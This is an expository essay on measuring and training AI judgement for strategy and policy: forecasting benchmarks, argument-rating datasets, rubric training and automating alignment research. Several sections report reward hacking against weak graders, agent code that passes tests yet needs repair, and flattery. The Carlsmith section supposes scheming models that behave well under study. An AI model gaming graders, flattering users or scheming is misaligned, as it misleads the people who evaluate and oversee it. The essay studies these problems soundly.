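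The models and the human judges all worked from anonymous project summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The 346 managers made three comparisons each, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

| Who made the ranking | Correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured by their own top five |
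|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one. Gemini clearly beat the managers on this measure, but its lead over the best investor was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The paper's results section gives the best investor's accuracy on pairs as 67%, but its discussion gives it as about 60%, which makes the AI's advantage look larger.

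The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, mostly because they mixed up the mediocre ones, but the last column shows that they were about as good as the best models at picking the big successes. An investor who could fund only five projects would have done well to follow either the managers or the best models, so which forecaster is better depends on the decision someone has to make.

Combining the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67. In a second test, which used 26 other projects and included no people, the models did somewhat worse, but their order from best to worst was broadly similar.

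Kickstarter is a favourable setting for AI because many earlier projects resemble the new ones, the results arrive within weeks, and everyone can agree on how much money a project raised. AI policy has none of these advantages. Csaszar told the University of Michigan's news service that the team doesn't claim a "chess moment" has arrived for strategy (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*).

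### Running a simulated company

Strategy also involves a series of decisions, each of which limits the next. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a business-school teaching simulation in which the player runs a battery company for eight simulated years. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales fall around the fourth year. A newer technology needs several years of research spending before it pays off, and might then grow very quickly.

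Each year, the model received the same information as a student and returned 14 numbers, including prices, sales forecasts and research budgets. Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company and its products so that models couldn't recall advice about the simulation from their training data. Their overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

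Models improved until early 2025, when o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all beat the students' average. The newest models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both the earlier models and the students, although they were better at science and mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned good profits from the old technology but often stopped investing in the new one.

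Whether that was bad strategy depends partly on the goal. Nobody told the models how to weigh profit against growth, and an owner who cared only about eight years of profit might have been happy with GPT-5's results. Allen and McDonald therefore reran the test with instructions to concentrate on the new technology. The newest models did only slightly better, so the unclear goal explains only part of their weakness. With these instructions, o3-mini did much worse because it spent too much on the new technology too early.

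The students had an advantage because they were taking a course on this kind of problem. The study also includes no models from 2026, so it can't show whether the decline continued. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at strategy. A legislature would face a similar choice between present and future benefits if it had to choose between a cheap rule that works today and an institution that takes years to build.

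### Could strategy become checkable?

These studies are part of a wider argument among strategy researchers, which the journal *Strategy Science* took up in a 2026 special issue. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a set of short essays, Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) disagree about whether AI could do the work if researchers found better ways to measure it.

Csaszar thinks AI could learn strategy. In his view, it learned chess because every game ends in a clear result, and strategy lacks an equivalent signal. He wants researchers to create one by building standard prediction tasks, having experts compare plans written by AI and by people, and testing abilities such as causal reasoning. He thinks an AI system could then generate millions of possible strategies, discard the weak ones and improve with practice. In the near term, he would use AI where results come quickly and can be checked,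 and keep people in charge where the stakes are high and feedback is weak.

Teppo Felin argues that AI can't do strategy at all, because it learns from patterns in the past, while strategists form new theories about what would cause a different future. He imagines a language model trained on everything written up to 1633. The model's answer to whether the Earth moves around the Sun, as Galileo claimed, would be no, because that was the view in most of the texts.

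Felin also cites a study of venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. They became better at spotting companies like those that had succeeded before, but less likely to fund the unusual ones that became rare, enormous successes. The same risk exists in policy, where an agent might keep recommending rules that governments have used for other industries. But the study doesn't show that AI systems can never go beyond their training data, and OpenAI's mathematics results from October 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim. Mathematicians, though, can check whether a new idea works, which strategists usually can't do.

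Jessica Hullman's objection is narrower and, for policy, harder to answer. She accepts that AI can summarise information, generate ideas and simulate scenarios. But strategists revise their goals and their understanding of the problem as they work, and she thinks people must check that the result still reflects what they want. Past results may make it possible to train a model on routine decisions, but she doubts that anyone knows what the right answers in the training data should be for major decisions that call for something new.

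Karim Lakhani replies that critics compare AI with an ideal strategist, while real executives work from incomplete information and rules of thumb, and most new strategies combine existing ideas. He points to a study in which experienced dentists missed 49% of cavities, and argues that people shouldn't demand perfection from AI when they don't demand it from experts. Comparing AI with experts is a fair way to decide whether to use it, but it requires measuring how well both perform. Researchers could do that for cavities because they could find out who was right.

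The special issue's introduction, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, separates what AI can do from what organisations will let it do. It predicts that organisations will first hand over decisions where they can score results often, limit the damage from mistakes, state the goal clearly and hold someone responsible. Legislators deciding on an audit law would struggle at least to score results often and to state the goal clearly. They might keep the decision for themselves even if an AI system would make a better one, because they would have no good way to tell.

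### Scoring memos later

Part of the difficulty may be temporary, since people can score a memo's predictions once their dates arrive. An agent might predict a 60% chance that at least one company's first audit report will describe a material deviation, and a 15% chance that a court will block the law before then. If the first happens and the second doesn't, the average Brier score is:

(0.4² + 0.15²) / 2 = 0.091

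A company could use such scores to train its agents. For some questions, pastcasting would remove the wait for outcomes. The company could give an agent the evidence available before a past policy decision, ask for a memo and score the memo's predictions at once.

It would take many memos, though. On BTF-2, the company's own system beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.011, with a margin of error of roughly 0.0055 in either direction on 1,367 questions. Margins of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so for a memo with 20 predictions the margin would be about:

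0.0055 × √(1,367 / 20) = 0.045

That is four times as large as the difference between the two systems, so one memo would provide almost no evidence about which was better. A hundred memos might provide enough, as long as their predictions didn't all depend on the same few events.

A good forecasting score wouldn't show that the recommendation was sound, though a poor score is often a good reason to distrust it. Two analysts with identical forecasts could still disagree about the law. An agent trained on these scores might learn to fill its memos with safe predictions and avoid the uncertain ones that legislators most need. Reviewers could prevent some of this by choosing the questions themselves, but then they would be doing part of the agent's job.

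### Policies that nobody has tried

Legislators usually want to compare what will happen if they pass a law with what will happen if they don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports conversations about such conditional questions with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff thought AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters and were preparing a new test.

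Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Suppose states tend to pass audit laws just after a serious AI accident, when more accidents are likely anyway. A forecaster could correctly predict more accidents in states with audit laws even if the laws prevent some of them. To estimate the law's effect, the forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in whether the law passed.

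An AI system could try making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but feasible for AI. At least one company already does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. Forecasts for combinations that don't occur also can't be checked, because nobody sees what would have happened.

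The institute's researchers hope to get around this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. That could show whether an AI system can distinguish what causes an outcome from what merely predicts it. The results would be weaker evidence about real legislatures, where people may respond in ways the game's designers never included.

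### Distant events and missing questions

Most of the evidence that AI forecasts well comes from short-range questions. Every BTF-2 question had an answer within about two and a half months. FutureSearch warns that accuracy on its pastcasting questions, which cover months, may not carry over to its commercial forecasts of company finances, some of which run to 2035.

Pastcasting could in principle reach much further back. Felin mentions language models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on text from before dates such as 1913 or 1946. Someone could ask such a model about events decades after its cutoff date and score the answers immediately. Felin thinks these models mostly repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. They were also trained on far less text than current models, so a poor result wouldn't show what a stronger system could do.

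Forecasters have been weak at predicting AI progress, as Todd's scoring of past forecasts showed, and many governance decisions depend on that progress. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A system that is excellent at predicting elections and court rulings could still be poor at predicting when an audit law will need to change.

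Forecasting tests also leave out much of the work of choosing questions. In the two BTF benchmarks, agents are given every question already written, along with the rules for deciding the answer. Agents do choose smaller questions along the way, and Cassi AI's system generates them as a regular step, but these help answer a final question that is already set. A strategy researcher first has to notice which future events matter. Claude failed at a small version of this task when forecasting the Brazilian vote, because it looked up the bill's progress but did not look into who needed the bill to pass.

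## The reply that judgement can be trained and measured without known answers

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle what rights digital beings should have. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions like this conceptual. A conceptual question has no ground truth that anyone can realistically reach and no widely accepted method for answering it, but people can make progress by weighing arguments.

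Most philosophical questions are conceptual. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because researchers agree on how to find out. Policy questions often have both conceptual and non-conceptual parts. Someone choosing a voting system has to decide which properties a good system should have. That is a conceptual question, but a mathematician can prove whether any system could have all of those properties.

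Cooper and colleagues accept that nobody can check the answers to conceptual questions. They argue that people can still judge the arguments, and that these judgements can help make AI systems better at this kind of reasoning.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most total good. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions depend on more than consequences, citing the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. He could also object that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of good. A reader who doesn't know whether utilitarianism is true can still see that both objections are sensible, that the trolley objection attacks something more central, and that the infinity objection can be made harder to dispute.

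Cooper and colleagues also think people can judge an argument more easily when they see it alongside the claims and arguments it responds to. If Alice had said she was discussing only finite cases, for example, the infinity objection would hardly count against her.

The same might work for the audit law. Suppose an advocate writes that outside auditors will find faults that companies would rather hide, and a critic replies that auditors see only what companies choose to show them. People on both sides could probably agree that this is a serious objection. If the advocate had already explained that the Illinois Act gives auditors access to all material reasonably necessary, both sides could probably also agree that the critic had to explain how companies would get around that.

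As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This supports the claim that people can agree about arguments, but it casts some doubt on the further claim that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. If philosophers can agree about which arguments matter and still disagree about the answers, a legislature with an excellent AI judge of arguments might stop relying on bad arguments but stay just as divided.

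### From a critique to a score

The dataset pairs position texts with critiques. A position text can be a single claim or a long essay, and many come from books, blogs and students' philosophy coursework. Each pair goes through these steps:

1. A person or an AI model writes a critique that tries to refute the position.
2. An expert reads both, without seeing a label that says who wrote the critique.
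3. The expert gives the critique a score from 0 to 1 for each of several qualities. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, and clarity is how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means. "Dead weight" is the share that contributes nothing to the argument. A further score records whether the critique sticks to a single issue.
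4. The expert gives an overall score, starting from centrality multiplied by strength and adjusting it for insight, errors and padding.
5. If two experts give very different scores, they discuss the pair and may revise their ratings. The dataset keeps the original ratings as well.

For short texts, a rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

Centrality has a fairly exact meaning. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently of each other, and that either one would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. If a critique shows that X is false, the chance falls to 50%, so the centrality of attacking X is:

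(0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75 = 1/3

If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1. Multiplying the two gives 1/3, so a reader who found the position convincing should lose a third of their confidence in it.

One published example concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The position claims to bridge the gap with this argument:

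- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone could accept it while rejecting her moral views. The critique that the argument fails because this premise already contains an "ought" is therefore wrong. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise. If all her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim.

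Three experts rated both critiques:

| | Critique of the first premise | Critique of the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques are clear and brief, and both address the core of the argument, so a reader can tell them apart only by following the logic. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique an overall score of 0.9 and called it "excellent". Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

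### How far the experts agree

Most examples are less clean than the is/ought one. Another position is that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets them vote honestly rather than strategically. A critic replies that a voter who likes candidates A and B about equally and hates C still has to think strategically, because she should vote only for A if she is confident that C will lose. Four experts gave this critique strengths ranging from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores fell between 0.27 and 0.35. The team found that raters often divide credit differently between strength and centrality, so it compares only the product of the two.

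To test agreement more thoroughly, four to six people rated up to 52 critiques each without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed the critiques for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a scale where 0 means identical ratings, their first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Afterwards, the raters' differences fell to between 0.058 and 0.069.

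The method needs raters to agree on the strength of a critique even when they disagree about whether its conclusion is right, and in one case they largely did.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion, and one was about a policy under which the state would make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed partly about whether anyone who held the position would already have considered the objection. Such objections are common in policy debates. For example, everyone who supports an audit law knows that audits cost money, so experts might differ widely over how much credit a critic deserves for mentioning it.

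### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of this dataset with two other benchmarks. The project is a collaboration between Redwood Research and Anthropic.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against position texts | 60% | About 85 |
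| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be logically consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing, and 100 to the highest possible score on all three. No model is likely to reach 100, because LMCA compares models with human ratings that are themselves noisy. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The team estimates from the agreement between experts that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about:

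0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. If the trend continues, the team loosely expects them to start approaching LMCA's ceiling around August 2027.

This is good evidence that models are improving at tasks where nobody knows the final answer. It doesn't show whether they are improving as fast at these tasks as at programming, because progress on the two isn't measured in a common unit. For governance, that comparison matters more than the absolute score. Cooper and colleagues themselves argue that a major factor in whether people address AI risks in time is how early AI can help with this work relative to when it acquires dangerous capabilities.

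ACCoRD checks a model's estimates for consistency, which requires no answer key. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the chance that a company will leave Illinois, while another estimates the chance that it will leave and publicly blame an audit law. If the second estimate is higher than the first, the two are inconsistent. The dataset has nearly 14,000 tests of 18 types, all written by models, but the index uses only the 567 that the team checked by hand.

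*Latent Coherence* (2026) supports this approach using a slightly more complicated rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that companies will show auditors everything important. It says that audits have a 60% chance of reducing risk if companies do this and a 10% chance if they don't. Its overall probability that audits reduce risk should then be:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

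If the model's answer to the direct question is 70%, its four numbers can't all be right. A reviewer can see this without knowing whether audits work. In tests of seven leading models, answers tended to be further from the truth on questions where a model was persistently inconsistent, and some models were about 4.5 times as consistent as others.

A consistency test can expose errors, but it can't show that a model's judgements are right. A model that started from a false theory of how companies behave, for instance, could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, acknowledges that such training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

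DTBench is closer to an ordinary exam. It covers situations in which someone can accurately predict a model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself. Epoch AI reports that it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%, and another 130 unscored questions about attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives one such attitude question, about two identical agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Experts who disagree about what these agents should do can still agree on what a given theory recommends. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the scored questions correctly, so DTBench can contribute little to further rises in the index.

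### What the index leaves out

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 arguments. The dataset has 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 arguments have only one. If Cooper consistently misjudges some kind of argument, a model that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that doesn't. A model that reasons better than the experts will also lose points wherever it disagrees with them. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. Their raters were a small group working on the same project, and legislators, trade unionists and company lawyers might agree with one another much less.

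A model could also score well as a judge partly by recognising who wrote each critique, rather than by assessing its quality. In the 2025 version of the dataset, the critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the team were almost always strong.

The index measures how well models judge arguments, but not yet how well they produce them. An agent might give a high rating to the objection that companies could use a clean audit report as a defence in court, yet never think of it when writing its own memo. In the team's method for testing this, one model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after seeing how experts rated earlier arguments against the same position. Cooper and colleagues call the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index.

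Much of the material is also far from policy. The topics include philosophy of mind, ethics and decision theory as well as politics and AI safety. When the team first offered the dataset to other researchers in 2025, only a small minority of it concerned AI safety or decision theory, though they planned to add more.

Policy arguments also depend on facts more than most philosophical arguments do. Under the rating instructions, experts check factual claims only when this is easy, and otherwise rely on their own estimate of whether they are true. This is reasonable for an argument about free will, but a critique of the audit law might depend entirely on whether audits reduced accidents in some other industry. An expert who hadn't studied that question would only be guessing.

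### Training a judge on the ratings

The ratings can train models as well as measure them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment in which Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, learned to predict the expert's ratings of critiques. The researchers then compared its judgements with the expert's on critiques it hadn't seen. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

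Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that experts rated 0.1 or less. The original Qwen rated 29% of them 0.9 or more, while the trained version rated none that highly. The original gave such high ratings to only 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. It may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. But the team had used AI judges to choose which model-written critiques to include, which may have favoured critiques that such judges overrate.

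The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised their wording. In a follow-up on one test set, longer training on only 262 critiques cut its error from 0.111 to 0.053. Choosing at random between two critiques would give a much higher error. At 5 to 15 minutes per rating, an expert could rate 262 short critiques in about 22 to 66 hours. Training data from expert judgement therefore seems fairly quick to collect, and Forethought has called for more of it.

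But the experiment trained a judge, and a governance researcher would need a model to produce good arguments. The next step would be to have another model write arguments and reward it when the judge rates them highly. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem, because that model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

### Rubrics and AI judges as rewards

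Researchers have already tried a similar kind of training in other fields. In rubric-based training, each question comes with a list of criteria for a good answer, and an AI grader decides which ones the answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share that it meets. A rubric for a memo on the audit law might give 3 points for describing existing state laws, 3 for estimating costs, 2 for discussing an objection and 2 for containing no false statements. A memo that does everything except avoid false statements would earn:

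(3 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.8

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a model trains on such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

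With the weak grader, the rewards kept rising while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Among the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early in the medical training to 65% by the end. In the science training, it rose from 63% to 75%. Many of the grader's mistakes were simple, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, treating something implied as stated, or giving credit for merely mentioning the right topic.

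The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, and the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of the new medical credits, with no upward trend. The model also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. If grader mistakes were the only problem, a company could fix most of it by paying for a better grader.

But the rubrics had gaps. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. When the same three models judged without rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

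About 90% of the points in the medical rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and fewer than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The imbalance is a plausible explanation for the decline, since people can list what an answer should include far more easily than all the ways it could mislead, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't establish that it was the cause. All the judges were AI models, and the team ran each training setup only once.

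A company that trained agents on rubrics for policy memos might have the same problem. The agents could learn to mention every stakeholder, objection and existing law without weighing any of them well. Medical rubrics can draw on established facts, but experts might not agree on a rubric for the audit question. The remaining errors would also tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising against the same list. To track reward hacking, it has a stronger judge model from another family grade the same answers, but notes that even this judge's grades aren't ground truth. Neither method can add an important consideration that nobody, human or AI, has thought of.

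### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

Companies might not need to train models on policy questions. Skill learned on mathematics and programming problems might carry over, as it seems to have carried over to proofs in ordinary prose.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how far gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before that training. On average, the models gained 2.87% in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19% in others. One programming model gained about 30% in programming and lost about 23% in other subjects.

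The models in this comparison had gone through many different kinds of training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that depend more on knowledge. Gains in mathematics and programming carried over to each other but not to legal, financial or medical reasoning. The legal, financial and medical tests had known answers, so the gains failed to carry over even to questions much easier to grade than a choice about audit policy.

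Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, got more encouraging results. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems with an automatic check, and another on open-ended chat prompts with a model of human preferences as the judge. All scores are percentages:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
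|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, mathematics training produced 45% of the gain that chat training did:

(29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) = 0.45

On Arena-Hard, the same calculation gives 71%. So a good deal carried over, but extra training with automatic checks didn't seem to close the rest of the gap. Another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, and got almost the same conversation scores as the mathematics copy.

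The results may differ partly because the two studies started with different models. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions, whereas Yin and colleagues started with a raw text predictor. Some of that model's improvement in conversation may have come from learning to give a usable answer at all. Another AI model graded the conversations, and good conversation isn't the same as good judgement about policy. Both studies used models far smaller than the best current ones, which may transfer skills better.

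Both found that skill carries over more readily in the opposite direction. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the chat copy almost matched the mathematics copy at mathematics, although it was trained without an answer key. Models trained on questions without known answers may therefore not have to lose other skills. But training intended to help governance research could also make models better at the mathematics and programming that speed up AI development.

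In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested this more directly on the conceptual dataset by comparing several models with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that companies had trained mainly on mathematics and programming. Thinking made little difference to how well the models judged critiques. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were well within the margin of error. The team's best guess was that the training didn't carry over to conceptual questions.

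*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later reported a small test in which written reasoning lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050. Newer models may have learned to reason better about such questions, but the two tests made different comparisons. The later test compared written reasoning with an immediate rating, whereas in the 2025 test even the models without "thinking" could work through the critique step by step before they answered.

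## The reply that machine-learning research needs the same judgement

The training-recipe question is easy to check partly because people have already made the difficult decisions. Someone chose which changes were worth trying and decided that the goal should be to lower error on held-out web text. If a change helps a small model and harms a large one, someone has to work out why. No program can immediately check whether these judgements are right.

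On this view, machine learning and governance differ only in how much judgement they need. If agents never acquire judgement, AI research will stall on the parts that need it, and governance won't fall so far behind. If companies do build agents with good judgement, governance researchers can use them too.

### What automatic checks miss

METR's *Research Update* describes an August 2025 experiment that compared automatic tests with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and they had written tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial extra work, including the four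 that had passed every test.

All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent's work was therefore useful, but less useful than its test results suggested.

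The model is now very old, the agent was basic, and large projects have stricter standards than most. METR also thought that agents might be improving at documentation and style as quickly as at core programming, but from a lower starting point. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but it shows that a program can pass good tests and still need work.

Sometimes the tests themselves are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. A company that trained its models to raise that score would partly be training them to satisfy bad tests. OpenAI used both human reviewers and human-supervised agents to find the faults, so agents can already help with some of this work.

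Machine-learning research also produces claims that few people can check from what its developers publish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The same share reported any method for checking whether an idea was new. Developers could make runs easier to reproduce with little effort by publishing more records. Novelty is harder to address, and even the people classifying the systems for the survey agreed less often about it.

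### Three ways to judge research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate the results:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a clear measure improved | Lowering a model's error on internet text |
| "Normal science" | Use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Biology, physics, mathematics |
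| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Philosophy, futurism, some political debate |

A result's place in the table depends on how it can be checked, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A forecast about 2040 does count, because nobody can compare it with the outcome when deciding whether to rely on it.

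Carlsmith thinks AI development includes a lot of work of the first kind and some of the second. Researchers have to come up with hypotheses, interpret data and decide which experiment to run next. He notes that he doesn't do this research himself and is giving his impression of it.

If Carlsmith is right, machine-learning research does need judgement, but mostly the kind that biologists and physicists need, and experiments expose many of their mistakes. The main questions in governance and strategy tend to be conceptual, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions. He considers even philosophers' agreement about which work is excellent too limited to be reassuring.

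He takes some comfort from the fact that AI developers face the same difficulties as everyone else. An agent that flatters its users could praise a company's flawed plan for building more advanced AI, and the company would lose time and money. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to find better ways to evaluate this kind of work, which other fields could also use.

But failed training runs are easier to recover from than mistaken safety assessments. Governance researchers might also get capable AI assistants only after the decisions for which they most needed them. Companies might concentrate on automating AI research and leave other sciences until late in a period of very fast progress. They might also train models on measurable tasks until the models become good at everything else, which could require much more powerful systems that might be more likely to scheme.

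### Using experiments to automate the rest

Carlsmith proposes automating the parts of alignment research that people can check by experiment, then using the resulting agents to help automate the conceptual parts. He distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. AI systems could help reviewers find faults in the work. Researchers could evaluate the process by studying how a model behaves on tasks they can check and testing how well this predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

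One line of experiments tests whether a weak supervisor can bring out a stronger model's abilities. Researchers train the strong model on a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes, then compare both models with the correct answers to see whether the strong one does better. This is a rough substitute for a person supervising a superhuman AI. The experiment produces a score, so agents can try changes and keep the ones that raise it. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project in which agents working in parallel did this and beat a limited human baseline.

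One objection is that building an AI system that can do conceptual research itself takes conceptual research. Carlsmith answers that developers don't need to do much physics to build an AI physicist. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building the first good AI alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Still, somebody would have to combine the experimental results into an overall judgement of whether those systems were safe, which is partly conceptual work.

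AI help for reviewers may also have limits. Carlsmith doubts it would easily enable average workers on an online task platform to evaluate new string theory research. A scheming model could mislead the people studying it by behaving well in their experiments.

Governance researchers could adapt the plan. Agents could use past decisions with known results to test many ways of helping officials spot bad policy arguments. Those trials might work well for a question like how often audits find deliberately planted faults. But for the audit law as a whole, researchers would have few past decisions to use and might disagree about which had turned out well.

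### How much of science is conceptual?

One critic argued in the comments on the essay that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. The critic had found two conflicting figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would probably have produced the same two numbers. According to the critic, one experiment didn't measure what the researchers thought it did, because a messenger can leave the gap between two cells before either cell reabsorbs it.

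A scientist who only repeated experiments might never think of this. The critic concluded that training on experimental results wouldn't produce a good AI scientist unless it also happened to produce conceptual skill. But science needs that skill, so companies would have a commercial reason to develop it.

Carlsmith accepted that science is full of conceptual thinking and that the market would reward AI systems for doing it well. But his category concerns how people evaluate an idea once someone has proposed it. If an AI system suggested that the messengers leave the gap before reabsorption, biologists could probably design an experiment to test the suggestion. He expects evaluation to remain harder for questions that resemble philosophy or futurism.

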